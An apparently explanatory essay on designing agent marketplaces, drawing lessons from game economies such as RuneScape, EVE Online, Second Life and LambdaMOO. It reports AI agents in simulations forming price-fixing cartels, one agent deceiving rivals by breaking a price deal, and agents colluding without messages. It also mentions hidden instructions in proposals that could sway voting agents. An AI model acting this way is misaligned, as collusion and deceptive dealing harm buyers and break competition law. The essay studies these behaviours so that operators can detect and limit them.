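Jagex opened RuneScape's Grand Exchange in November 2007 to match buyers with sellers automatically. RuneScape's *The Grand Exchange* explains that players could trade only within 5% of an item's market price, which followed the prices of recent trades. Jagex expected this limit to prevent manipulation.

Groups called merchanting clans found a way to profit anyway. *What is Merchanting?* describes how clan leaders chose an item and a target price, and members bought as much as they could at the highest permitted price. The market price rose with each update, which attracted outsiders. When the price reached the target, the clan sold everything. At 5% a day, the price would double in 15 days.

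The profit came from whoever bought last, often the clan's own junior members. One player, in Altered Gamer's *Rs Guide to Merchanting*, recalls waiting for the leaders' signal and seeing the price drop by half before managing to sell. The price band may have made this worse, because sellers with unwanted stock could not cut their prices enough to find a buyer.

The band was also a lot of work for Jagex. In RuneScape's *Future Changes to Recent Updates*, the company admitted that some of its more than 15,000 starting prices were wrong and announced a team to manage the exchange. Jagex removed the band in February 2011. According to RuneScape's *The Wilderness and Free Trade Return!*, the exchange still had a guide price that could move by at most 5% a day, but players were free to ignore it.

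Old School RuneScape's exchange opened in 2015 without a price band. *The Grand Exchange* (Old School RuneScape, 2015) acknowledged that this made manipulation considerably easier than in 2007. Jagex therefore limited how much each player could buy, made manipulation an offence that players could report, and monitored trades for it. Manipulation continued despite these measures, and the Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Merchanting* still lists it among the ways to make money.

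The purchase limits apply to each account over four hours. According to the wiki, one player can use more dragon dart tips in that time, for example, than the limit of 11,000 allows. A clan with 100 accounts could buy 1.1 million, so the limit may inconvenience an honest player more than a clan.

### How undercutting can ruin every seller

Suppose five sellers offer the same service. Each unit costs 1 to provide, and each seller also has a fixed cost of 2 a day. Thirty buyers come every day. If all five charge 2, each makes six sales:

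profit = 6 × (2 − 1) − 2 = 4

Now one seller cuts its price to 1.90. Its profit depends on how many sellers each buyer compares, because only buyers who see the lower price can choose it.

| Sellers each buyer compares | Sales by the undercutter | Its daily profit | Daily profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.40 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 18 | 14.20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 30 | 25.00 | −2.00 |

A seller that cuts its price loses money when buyers see only one seller, but when they see all five, it takes every sale and its rivals have to respond. Five sellers that share the thirty buyers equally need a price of at least 1.33 to cover their costs, while one seller that serves all thirty needs only 1.07. Undercutting can therefore continue below 1.33, at prices where sellers that shared the market equally would lose money.

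Karten and colleagues, whose used-car experiment tested fake sellers, also ran a simulation with these costs. Five firms, all using the same AI model, set prices and bought stock for 365 simulated days, with about 30 buyers a day. Each firm began with 500 in cash and went bankrupt if its cash fell below zero. The experiment ran each setting three times, for a total of 15 firms. When each buyer compared three firms, the results were:

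| Model | Bankruptcy rate | Bankrupt firms out of 15 | Final price relative to unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 13 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 10 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until their prices fell below cost, and the survivors then charged high prices. Newer models have replaced all three, so the differences between them are weak evidence about today's agents.

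Karten and colleagues also instructed some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. With three such Gemini firms, the bankruptcy rate stayed above 80%, but with five it fell to 7%. When buyers compared all five firms, more than 65% went bankrupt with every model, even if all five had this instruction. A firm that refuses to sell at a loss can still fail because a slightly cheaper rival gets all the customers.

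Bankruptcy is unusually likely in the simulation because each firm pays a daily tax of 5% of its cash on top of a fixed cost of 2 a day. A firm that sold everything at cost could cover the fixed cost from its savings for 250 days without the tax, but with the tax it would run out of money on day 51. The simulation also has no way for new firms to enter, whereas in an open marketplace a survivor charging more than three times its costs would soon attract competitors.

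### When agents keep prices high

AI agents have also formed cartels. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism reported. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

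These agreements did not always last. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a test in which drinks cost the agents $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals to charge at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. If three machines share 30 customers equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of $6.50. If one attracts all 30 by charging a cent less, it makes $19.20. Claude Opus 5 nevertheless finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

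The instructions in a test of Claude Mythos Preview may have encouraged ruthless behaviour. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work with Anthropic, the prompt threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. But agents have also proposed cartels in a simulated auction. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* quotes an agent with a cost of $65 that suggested a minimum price of $66 and told the others not to undercut it. The study's quotes come from the games it rated most serious, so they don't show how often this happens.

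Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier research in which simple learning programs did so, and credits Fish and colleagues with the first experiments on language models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues then varied the number and type of sellers. They told "patient" agents to value future profits and short-sighted ones to focus on immediate profit.

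| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a simple learning program that kept adapting | 8% |

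The effect of more sellers fits standard theory. Suppose sellers keep to a high price until one undercuts, after which a price war begins and never ends. An agreement can last if:

δ ≥ (U − A) / (U − W)

Here A is a seller's daily profit under the agreement, U is its profit on the day it undercuts, and W is its daily profit in the price war. The seller values a dollar of profit tomorrow at δ times a dollar today.

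In the earlier example, where every buyer compares all prices, U is 25. If W is 0, δ has to be at least 0.84 with five sellers, where A is 4, and at least 0.48 with two sellers, where A is 13. Quick responses also help an agreement last, because the undercutter has less time to profit before its rivals retaliate. A high enough δ makes an agreement possible, but sellers may still never reach one.

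In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that prices also depend on how sellers set up their agents. Two agents competed to sell identical goods, and the one with the lower price won all the buyers. Agents that saw every recent price, including their rival's, and set a new price each round could keep prices high, while those that saw only a summary of their own results and changed their approach every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. The two setups differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered most.

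High prices are therefore more likely when there are two or three patient sellers that can see and respond to one another's prices, especially if they can exchange messages. Prices are more likely to collapse when there are more sellers, buyers compare many offers, and sellers can't cover their fixed costs from savings. A market with five sellers may still lack competition if one owner controls three of them.

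### Telling the causes apart

An operator needs records of accounts, costs and messages as well as prices.

| Cause | Evidence to look for | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sellers | Prices stay high after costs fall, sellers rarely undercut, or messages propose a minimum | A shared supplier raised its prices |
| Manipulation by one trader | One owner accounts for most purchases, or trades with itself | One customer has a large, genuine order |
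| Unplanned collapse | Several sellers cut prices repeatedly, sell below cost and then leave | A new method made the service cheaper |

Recalculating the price without the largest owner's trades would have revealed much of the faction-warfare scheme, but it would not expose a cartel like OTEC, whose members were separate groups that actually restricted supply.

The operator can also test whether sellers are responding to one another. It could choose half of the markets at random and delay sellers' access to rivals' prices there for a few weeks. If prices fall only in those markets, sellers were probably using the data to keep prices high, whether or not they had agreed to do so.

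### What each tool can do

| Tool | Use in games | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | RuneScape, 2007–2011 | Staff have to keep thousands of reference prices accurate |
| Trading halt | Diablo III and New World, after duplication bugs | Honest trade stops too |
| Limit on price changes | EVE Online makes traders wait five minutes between changes to an order | Sellers respond slowly to real changes in cost |
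| Fee for price changes | EVE Online | Honest corrections and price cuts cost money |
| Published market data | EVE Online's economic reports and RuneScape's guide prices | Sellers can use it to monitor one another |
| Penalties | Old School RuneScape punishes manipulation, while EVE allows cartels | Staff have to investigate, and may punish innocent sellers |

A price band would be a poor choice for most agent services. Custom reports, for example, have no standard price, and a minimum price above cost would keep prices high, as a cartel does. A private minimum that each owner sets in its own software is safer. It prevents sales below cost, though it does not guarantee enough customers to stay in business.

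A halt gives people time to find out why a price is moving. For example, a marketplace could block further price changes for ten minutes if the average price halves within an hour. The rule has to be automatic because agents act faster than staff. It also needs to ignore trades between accounts with the same owner, or a trader could use them to trigger a halt on purpose.

Limiting how often sellers can change prices is more promising. If each cut is 5%, a price of 2 falls below a cost of 1 after 14 cuts. That takes 14 minutes at one cut a minute but two weeks at one a day. A limit can also weaken a cartel, since a member that undercuts the others keeps its extra customers for longer before they can respond. A limit of one change an hour would suit a service with stable costs, but not one that resells computing power whose price changes every minute.

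A fee for changing prices is harder to set. In the example where buyers compare three sellers, undercutting the others raises a seller's profit by 10.20 on the first day. A fee of 0.10 would not discourage that price cut, while a fee of 10 would protect a cartel by making price cuts expensive. A small fee can still reduce pointless price changes that burden the marketplace's servers.

Publishing data helps outsiders notice manipulation, but some published figures are easy to manipulate. RuneScape's *Road to Restoration GE Improvements Preview* describes plans to share completed trades with the game's wiki and display the average of the last ten. Jagex withholds the exact formula for the official market price to make it harder to manipulate. A single trade can easily move the ten-trade average. If nine trades are at 100 coins and one is at 1,100, the average is 200. This average may be useful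 for browsing, but payouts should not depend on it.

Buyers need to see current offers, but sellers can often manage with delayed totals. *Unconventional Exchange*, a 2019 paper on Old School RuneScape, notes that players could not see the prices in one another's open offers. An agent marketplace could also hide sellers' prices from one another, but a seller could sign up as a buyer to see them. The marketplace can more easily control how many offers it shows each buyer. Showing more offers makes undercutting profitable, which weakens a cartel but can worsen a price war.

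Penalties work best when there is proof of an agreement, such as messages on the marketplace's own system. Price-fixing between competing businesses is illegal in many countries, so an operator there can't allow it as EVE does. Tests by Keppo and colleagues with GPT-5-mini suggest that telling agents to avoid collusion can help. A marketplace could require such an instruction, but it can't easily check that agents running on their owners' computers have it.

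If many sellers use the same model, they may keep prices high without an agreement that anyone could punish. They may also all join a price war, as the Gemini firms did, and an update to the model could suddenly change how the whole market behaves. A mix of models may help, but varying only their size is not enough, since Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller model kept prices almost as high as two models of the same size.

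Making it easy for new sellers to enter is the most useful remedy for both high prices and the aftermath of a collapse. CCP did something similar when it gave manufacturers an alternative to technetium. An operator can recruit independent sellers, show newcomers to some buyers and keep entry deposits refundable. If a price war drives out four code scanners and the survivor triples its price, a new scanner can start taking the survivor's customers the same day.

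## Sharing rule-making and limiting the operator's power

Nearly every remedy for fraud, cartels and fake accounts gives the operator more power, which it could misuse. An operator with the power to cancel cheats' balances and change the catalogue to break up cartels could also cancel an honest seller's balance or change the catalogue to help a friend. Game companies have always had such powers. Players began to ask for a say after companies changed rules that their property depended on, let insiders profit, or closed accounts with everything in them.

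### The blueprint scandal in EVE Online

In EVE Online, a blueprint lets its holder manufacture a particular item, and players could win some of the most valuable blueprints in raffles. In June 2006 a developer known as t20 used the company's internal tools to obtain six of them, five for ammunition and one for a warship, the Sabre. t20 belonged to Band of Brothers, one of the strongest player alliances, which was then able to use the blueprints.

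CCP discovered this during a routine check of staff accounts that summer, but players learned of it only in February 2007. A player called Kugutsumen, who spied on alliances for game currency, had read private messages between Band of Brothers' leaders. The Escapist reported that CCP banned him from the game. In a public confession, *On Recent Allegations*, CCP t20 (2007) insisted that he had acted alone and promised that the blueprints would go into a new raffle.

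The company's chief executive admitted that managers had been too lenient, since the usual penalty for such abuse was dismissal. According to *The Commitment* (CCP Hellmar, 2007), CCP had set up an Internal Affairs team that January to audit staff accounts more often, and would now automatically dismiss anyone found guilty. The team re-examined the records of the other suspected developers and cleared them. CCP still let its staff play, arguing that nobody can judge a game from statistics alone.

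The audit caught t20 in 2006, but the managers' response, which players could not see, was inadequate. More frequent audits would not have fixed that unless somebody outside management also received the results. When players made further allegations on 25 May 2007, Internal Affairs published its findings four days later in CCP Arkanon's *IA investigation update* (2007). This response was faster and more open, but CCP's employees were still judging their own colleagues.

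### The Council of Stellar Management

CCP proposed an elected council of players in November 2007 and held the first vote the following May. Members of the fifth council recall in Council of Stellar Management's *The CSM blogs* that some players suspected the council was a publicity stunt to cover up the scandal. The first council sent CCP a long list of requests, which got lost in the company's backlog.

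The council now has twelve members who serve for about a year. Players elect ten, and CCP picks the other two from the candidates who finished 11th to 20th. According to CCP's *The Council of Stellar Management*, members get regular meetings with developers, a five-day summit in Iceland, and confidential information about features that CCP may never release. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not use what they learn to profit in the game. CCP can dismiss members who break these rules.

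Candidates have to prove their identity to CCP, though the public learns only their country. The company also checks their record in the game. Under the candidate rules in CCP's *CSM 20* (2025), it can require someone with a well-known character to run under that character's name, to keep notorious players from running under a name voters don't recognize.

Voters rank up to ten candidates. A candidate who reaches a threshold wins a seat, and any surplus votes move to those voters' next choices. When nobody reaches the threshold, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those votes also move to the voters' next choices. With ten seats, the threshold starts at about one-eleventh of the votes.

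In the November 2026 election, which drew 32,675 votes, a candidate needed about 2,971 votes to win a seat. *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives* (wilhelm2451, 2026) reports that the largest alliance, Goonswarm Federation, got 6,470 accounts to submit exactly the same ballot. Those accounts cast 20% of the vote, enough for two seats with 528 votes left over. Goonswarm won a third seat in the 22nd round of counting, so most of the votes for that seat must have come from other ballots. Its three seats out of ten exceeded that 20% share, but the voting method kept a disciplined minority from taking every seat.

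Turnout fell by 34% from 2025, when 49,870 accounts voted, but was close to the totals for 2022 and 2024. The record is 59,109 votes, in 2012, which was only 16.63% of eligible accounts, according to CCP's *CSM7 Elections*. These are counts of accounts, and many EVE players have several. *Timeline for CSM 14 Election* (2019) explains that only paid accounts could vote, because people could create free ones in bulk to vote with. A player could still get a second vote by paying for a second subscription.

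CCP's *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) links to the full ballots and the counting program, so anyone can repeat the count. In a marketplace where votes are worth money, publishing full ballots could also let vote buyers check that they got the votes they paid for. A buyer could tell each seller to fill the lower places on the ballot in an unusual order, then look for that order in the published ballots.

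The council cannot block anything CCP does. At its launch, CCP's *The Council of Stellar Management* stressed that it would have no formal power. CCP credits recent councils with helping to choose dozens of small improvements, though it made that claim while recruiting candidates. wilhelm2451, a member of Goonswarm, thinks the company ignores representatives from the big alliances and does what it likes. Both may be right, since an advisory council is most useful when the company has no strong view.

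CCP's power over the council caused trouble in 2019. On 8 April it permanently banned a member known as Brisc Rubal for supposedly leaking confidential information. It also banned two other players for a year and confiscated their property, according to CCP's *Interim Statement on Brisc Rubal Follow-up Investigation* (2019). Seventeen days after announcing the bans, CCP withdrew the accusations against all three. In *Final Statement On Brisc Rubal Follow Up Investigation*, CCP Grendel (2019) admitted that the company had relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" and promised to return the property. CCP had not spoken to the accused at length until after it punished them.

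### Bragg v. Linden Research

Marc Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, sued the operator of Second Life after losing his virtual property there. He had bought a parcel of virtual land for $300 in April 2006. The operator, Linden Lab (Linden Research in the lawsuit), decided that he had used an exploit to get it cheaply, so it took back the land and then froze his whole account. Fortune's *Virtual worlds real litigation* (2007) reported that Bragg valued his property at about $6,000 and his currency balance at about $2,000.

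Linden had encouraged Second Life residents to think of their virtual property as their own. The opinion in *Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc* (Robreno, 2007) quotes the company's chief executive telling a magazine that what residents had in Second Life "is real and it is yours". But the terms of service let Linden close any account for any reason or none, keep a customer's money on mere suspicion of fraud, and change the terms by posting new ones on its website.

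The terms also required customers to take disputes to three arbitrators in San Francisco. Robreno refused to enforce that clause because customers had to accept the terms or stay out, and the clause was hidden in a long paragraph headed "General Provisions". He also objected that Linden could freeze an account and hold the money for as long as it liked, while the customer's only remedy was expensive arbitration.

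The ruling decided only where Bragg could bring his claim, not who owned the land. The two sides settled on confidential terms in October 2007, and Bragg got his account back (Duranske, 2007, *Bragg v. Linden Lab*). American courts have since become more willing to enforce arbitration clauses, so an operator can't count on the same ruling today.

A mock jury in a law course decided the question that the settlement left open. According to Virtually Blind's *Mock Trial of “Bragg v. Linden”*, the jury found 7–2 that Linden was right to take the property Bragg had gained through the exploit, but 6–3 that it was wrong to take the rest. The verdict has no legal force, but an operator could adopt a rule that it will confiscate only property gained through an exploit.

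Later, other residents whose accounts Linden had closed brought a class action. An early version of the settlement would have divided about $172,000 among some 57,000 people, or roughly $3 each, according to modemworld.me's *Evans et al vs Linden Lab* (2013). The court gave preliminary approval to a revised version that October. A lawsuit would cost most marketplace customers far more than their balance, so they depend on the operator's own procedures.

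### LambdaMOO's self-government

LambdaMOO went much further than EVE in handing decisions to its users. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, opened the text-based world to the public in February 1991. Users could write programs that changed the virtual world. Within a year it had thousands of registered players and often more than a hundred online at once, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*. The administrators, known as wizards, ran the software and also settled quarrels.

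In December 1992 Curtis announced that the administrators would stop making social decisions and act only as technicians. Players would have to resolve their own disputes, but he gave them no procedure.

A few months later, a user called Mr. Bungle ran a program that made other people's characters appear to perform sexual acts against their owners' will. The journalist Julian Dibbell described the case in *A Rape in Cyberspace*. Some players demanded that the administrators delete the account, others objected, and a long meeting ended without a decision. One administrator then deleted the account on his own. The person behind Mr. Bungle soon returned with a new character, Dr. Jest.

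Curtis responded by building a system of petitions and ballots. Stanford University's *Lambda MOO* and Stanford University's *The Government of LambdaMoo* describe the steps:

1. A player drafts a petition for a technical change that serves a social goal.
2. Ten other players sign it.
3. An administrator checks, among other things, that the change is feasible, safe for the system and unlikely to break any real-world law.
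4. The petition collects more signatures, equal to 5% of the average number of votes on past ballots.
5. Everyone can vote for two weeks, and the petition passes if yes votes outnumber no votes by at least two to one.
6. The administrators put the change into the code.

If past ballots had drawn 400 votes on average, a petition would need 20 signatures at the fourth step.

Players also set up arbitration for individual disputes, but a case involving a user called SamIAm caused an uproar over how the verdict was reached and over arbitration in general. In 1995, ballots on a constitution and a bill of rights failed. Stanford University attributes the failures to a lack of political interest and to unclear wording about how the proposals would restrict people's freedom.

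On 16 May 1996 the administrators took back their authority over social matters. They had concluded that they could not separate technical decisions from social ones, and that in three and a half years no one had found a way to stop disruptive players from making the administrators' work intolerable.

An operator could repeat several of the experiment's faults. The administrators gave up responsibility before anyone else was ready to take it. Only they could carry out the laws players passed, so they remained responsible for every result and took the blame. Ballots took two weeks, which is fine for a new rule but too slow to stop someone who is harassing people now. *Phantoms Crashers and Harassers* (2020), which discusses LambdaMOO, argues that communities can sustain their own government only in the right institutional environment. In LambdaMOO's case, that would have included administrators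 with a narrow, agreed power to act in an emergency.

### Laws, juries and private servers

A Tale in the Desert, an online game set in ancient Egypt that opened in 2003, had a similar system. Players wrote petitions, collected signatures and voted, and the developers coded the laws that passed. Players could also elect a Demi-Pharaoh, who could permanently ban up to seven other players. The cap limited the harm a vindictive winner could do. The game had no combat and a small, cooperative population, so its survival does not show that player-made laws would work among strangers competing for money.

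In 2011, Riot Games began asking players of League of Legends, its team game with millions of users, to judge cases rather than write laws. In this system, called the Tribunal, volunteers read the chat logs and match records of players whom others had repeatedly reported, then voted to punish or pardon them. After a year, Riot reported that volunteers had cast more than 47 million votes and that about half the cases had ended in punishment. Half of the players who received one warning never came before the Tribunal again. Some of them would probably have behaved better anyway, and Riot gave no comparison with similar players who had received no warning.

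At first, jurors earned a little game currency for voting with the majority. This rewarded them for guessing how others would vote, so a juror who suspected that most defendants were guilty could earn the currency without reading the case. Jeremy Blackburn and Haewoon Kwak later used records of 1.46 million accused players to train software to predict the verdicts. Their 2014 paper, *STFU NOOB!*, reports that the software did well when jurors had overwhelmingly agreed but less well in close cases. Riot took the Tribunal offline in 2014 and switched to automated penalties, which could take effect within minutes of a match.

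Seth Frey and Robert Sumner studied a larger number of communities in *Emergence of Integrated Institutions in a Large Population of Self-Governing Communities* (2019). They looked at about 5,000 servers for Minecraft, a building game that anyone can host. They used each server's installed add-on programs as a record of its rules, such as limits on who could build where, and measured success by the number of players who came back every week for a month.

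Among large servers, the successful ones had more rules, covering more kinds of problems, and relied more on rules that gave administrators power. The study is observational, so the rules may have been a response to crowding rather than a cause of popularity. The servers were "self-governing" only in the sense that each ran its own affairs. An administrator could be a dictator, but unhappy players could move to another server.

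### Whether these conditions hold for agents

Participation worked best when the people making decisions had a limited task and could see the evidence, and when someone could carry out what they decided. Each condition needs checking again in an agent marketplace.

| Condition | Evidence from games | In an agent marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can judge the question | League of Legends jurors read the chat log | Holds for a missing delivery, but less so for the quality of a market report |
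| Someone can carry out the decision | Developers coded the laws in A Tale in the Desert | Holds for fees and rankings, but not for reversing a settled stablecoin payment |
| Extra votes are expensive | EVE limited voting to paid accounts | Fails unless the operator adds a cost, because another agent costs almost nothing |
| People keep taking part | Most EVE accounts never vote, and LambdaMOO's players lost interest | Agents can read every proposal, but their owners may not know how they voted |
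| Unhappy participants can leave | Minecraft players can change servers | Holds for a buyer who can pay sellers directly, but a seller may lose its ratings by moving |

The most damaging problem is that owners can easily get extra votes by adding agents. Suppose a marketplace has 100 owners with one agent each and another owner with 200 agents. If every agent has a vote, the large owner has 200 of the 300 votes. LambdaMOO required a two-to-one majority, so under its rules this owner could supply all the signatures and pass any law alone. With one vote per owner, the same owner would have one vote of 101, or about 1%.

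Neither figure seems quite right if the 200 agents do real work, because their owner has more to lose from a bad rule than the others. A compromise is to give each owner votes equal to the square root of its number of agents. The large owner would then have about 14 votes against the others' 100, or 12% of the total. But an owner who can pass as 200 separate owners still gets 200 votes, so the compromise depends on verifying owners as much as one vote per owner does.

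If every AI agent had a vote, people who ran many agents could outvote those who ran few. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each (Roytburg, 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*). Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could get the agents' access keys, so an outsider could have cast all 1.5 million votes in an election by agents. Moltbook's makers quickly fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it to them.

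### Representing owners

Votes should belong to the agents' owners, because they pay the fees and suffer the losses. An agent could still read a long proposal, estimate what the change would have cost its owner last month, and recommend a vote. Many people who ignore EVE's elections might take part if they had that kind of help.

If an agent also casts the vote, the vote needs the same protection as a payment, because a proposal may contain hidden instructions to vote yes. Ordinary software could apply rules the owner set in advance, such as "vote against any fee above 5%", and leave all other proposals to the owner.

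Owners with better agents may also have more influence over a debate, even if everyone has one vote. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. These assistants would presumably also write more persuasive proposals and find more allies. An operator could limit this advantage by giving all voters the same neutral summary of each proposal, with estimates of its effect on small and large accounts.

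One vote per owner can still be unfair to one side of the market. In August 2026, x402 sellers on Base outnumbered buyers by about five to one. Some of those wallets share an owner, but if each had a different owner, sellers would have 83% of the votes and could abolish refunds. Giving buyers and sellers separate seats and requiring a majority of each to change the refund rules would prevent that. This requirement could also block useful changes, so it should apply only where the two sides clearly have opposite interests.

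### Juries of agents

Agents look well suited to jury work, since they cost little to run and can read a long record in seconds. The usual argument for a jury is that its members make different mistakes. If each of five jurors decides 70% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, the majority will be right in about 84% of cases.

Five copies of one model are no more independent than a model checking its own purchase. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority of a jury of five or five hundred is right in 70% of cases, the same as a single copy.

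Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

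An operator can test whether its jurors make the same mistakes by adding cases whose answers it already knows, such as a dispute over a program that failed its tests, and counting how often two jurors are both wrong. If each juror errs in 30% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 9%. If the figure is close to 30%, the second juror adds almost nothing. The operator could then let agents decide disputes over small sums and refer larger disputes, and any on which jurors disagree, to a person. It should also refer a random sample of unanimous verdicts, because agreement among similar models is weak evidence that they are right.

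Paying jurors for voting with the majority was a mistake in League of Legends, and it would be a worse one with agent jurors. Copies of one model can predict one another's votes very well, so they could collect the reward on every case without learning anything about the dispute.

### Agents as moderators and voters

In early 2026, Moltbook handed everyday moderation to an AI agent called Clawd Clawderberg. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, told NBC News that the agent welcomed newcomers, deleted spam and restricted abusive accounts by itself, and that he had no idea what it was doing. His account is evidence that an agent can moderate without constant help, but not that it moderates fairly. Nobody can judge how well it moderates without a count of mistaken removals or a person to whom users can appeal.

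*DAO-AI* (2025) describes an agent that voted on more than 3,000 past proposals from organizations whose members vote with digital tokens. Its choices mostly matched the real outcomes, though this is less impressive if most proposals pass. If voters approve 90% of proposals, software that always votes yes will match the outcome 90% of the time. A harder test would use only close votes, or proposals that members later regretted.

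People kept the final power in both cases. Schlicht could switch off the moderator, and the voting agent's choices had no effect. An operator that wants to experiment could likewise start by having agents propose decisions for staff to confirm or reject, and could publish how often staff disagree with the agents.

### Minimum checks on an operator

An operator can be trustworthy without holding elections, and holding them won't make up for keeping its rules secret. The following checks, each of which an outsider can test, are a reasonable minimum even for a small marketplace.

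| Check | What the operator does | How an outsider can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | States its fees, how it ranks sellers, and when it may freeze money or close an account | Ask which rule applied to a sample of past decisions |
| Notice of changes | Tells everyone at once, with a starting date | Compare the announcement with the dates when prices or rankings moved |
| Separate staff trading | Registers staff accounts and bars them from trading on unannounced changes | Ask who carried out the last audit and who received the results |
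| Logs | Records each change to a balance, ranking or rule, and who made it | Check old entries against copies or fingerprints held elsewhere |
| Appeal | Has a second person review the decision by a deadline | Ask how many appeals succeeded and how long they took |

An operator can announce ordinary changes in advance. The European Union's 2019 regulation on online platforms set a minimum of 15 days' notice for changes to business sellers' terms, which is a sensible starting point. Valve's sudden change to Counter-Strike items in 2025 shows how much money can depend on such a change. An operator still has to fix exploits immediately, so the rules should allow urgent changes without notice but require an explanation within a day or two, so that the operator can't simply call every change urgent.

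Staff will sometimes need to trade because they cannot understand the marketplace without using it, which is the same reason CCP gave. They can trade from registered accounts with low limits. The riskier information they hold is about upcoming changes. An employee who knows that the catalogue will soon favour sellers with high uptime could set up a seller that meets the new standard and top the list on the day of the change. The operator's own services need the same rules as staff accounts, because an operator that competes with its sellers has a reason to rank itself first.

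Logs protect customers only if the operator can't secretly rewrite them. One way to expose changes is to give an outside auditor a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the log's contents, for each day's log. Each new log also includes the previous day's hash, which links the logs in a chain. If somebody later changes an old entry, that day's hash no longer matches the auditor's copy. This method doesn't show that an entry was true in the first place, so the auditor should also check a sample of entries against payments and messages.

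A small elected panel could make these checks stronger than CCP's council did. It might receive the audit of staff accounts directly and have the right to delay any non-urgent change by two weeks. The delay would give customers time to object or withdraw their money without stopping the operator from running its business. Panel members would learn about changes early, so the limits on staff trading should apply to them too.

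An appeal is most useful while the disputed money is still frozen. Brisc Rubal waited 17 days for CCP to admit its mistake, and Bragg waited 17 months for a settlement. The operator should tell the owner what the evidence is, unless that would expose another customer or help the owner hide stolen money. It should also let the owner respond before it closes the account permanently. Meanwhile, it should freeze only the disputed amount, unless there are signs that the rest is stolen too. An owner with $8,000 in the marketplace and a $300 dispute could then still trade with $7,700.
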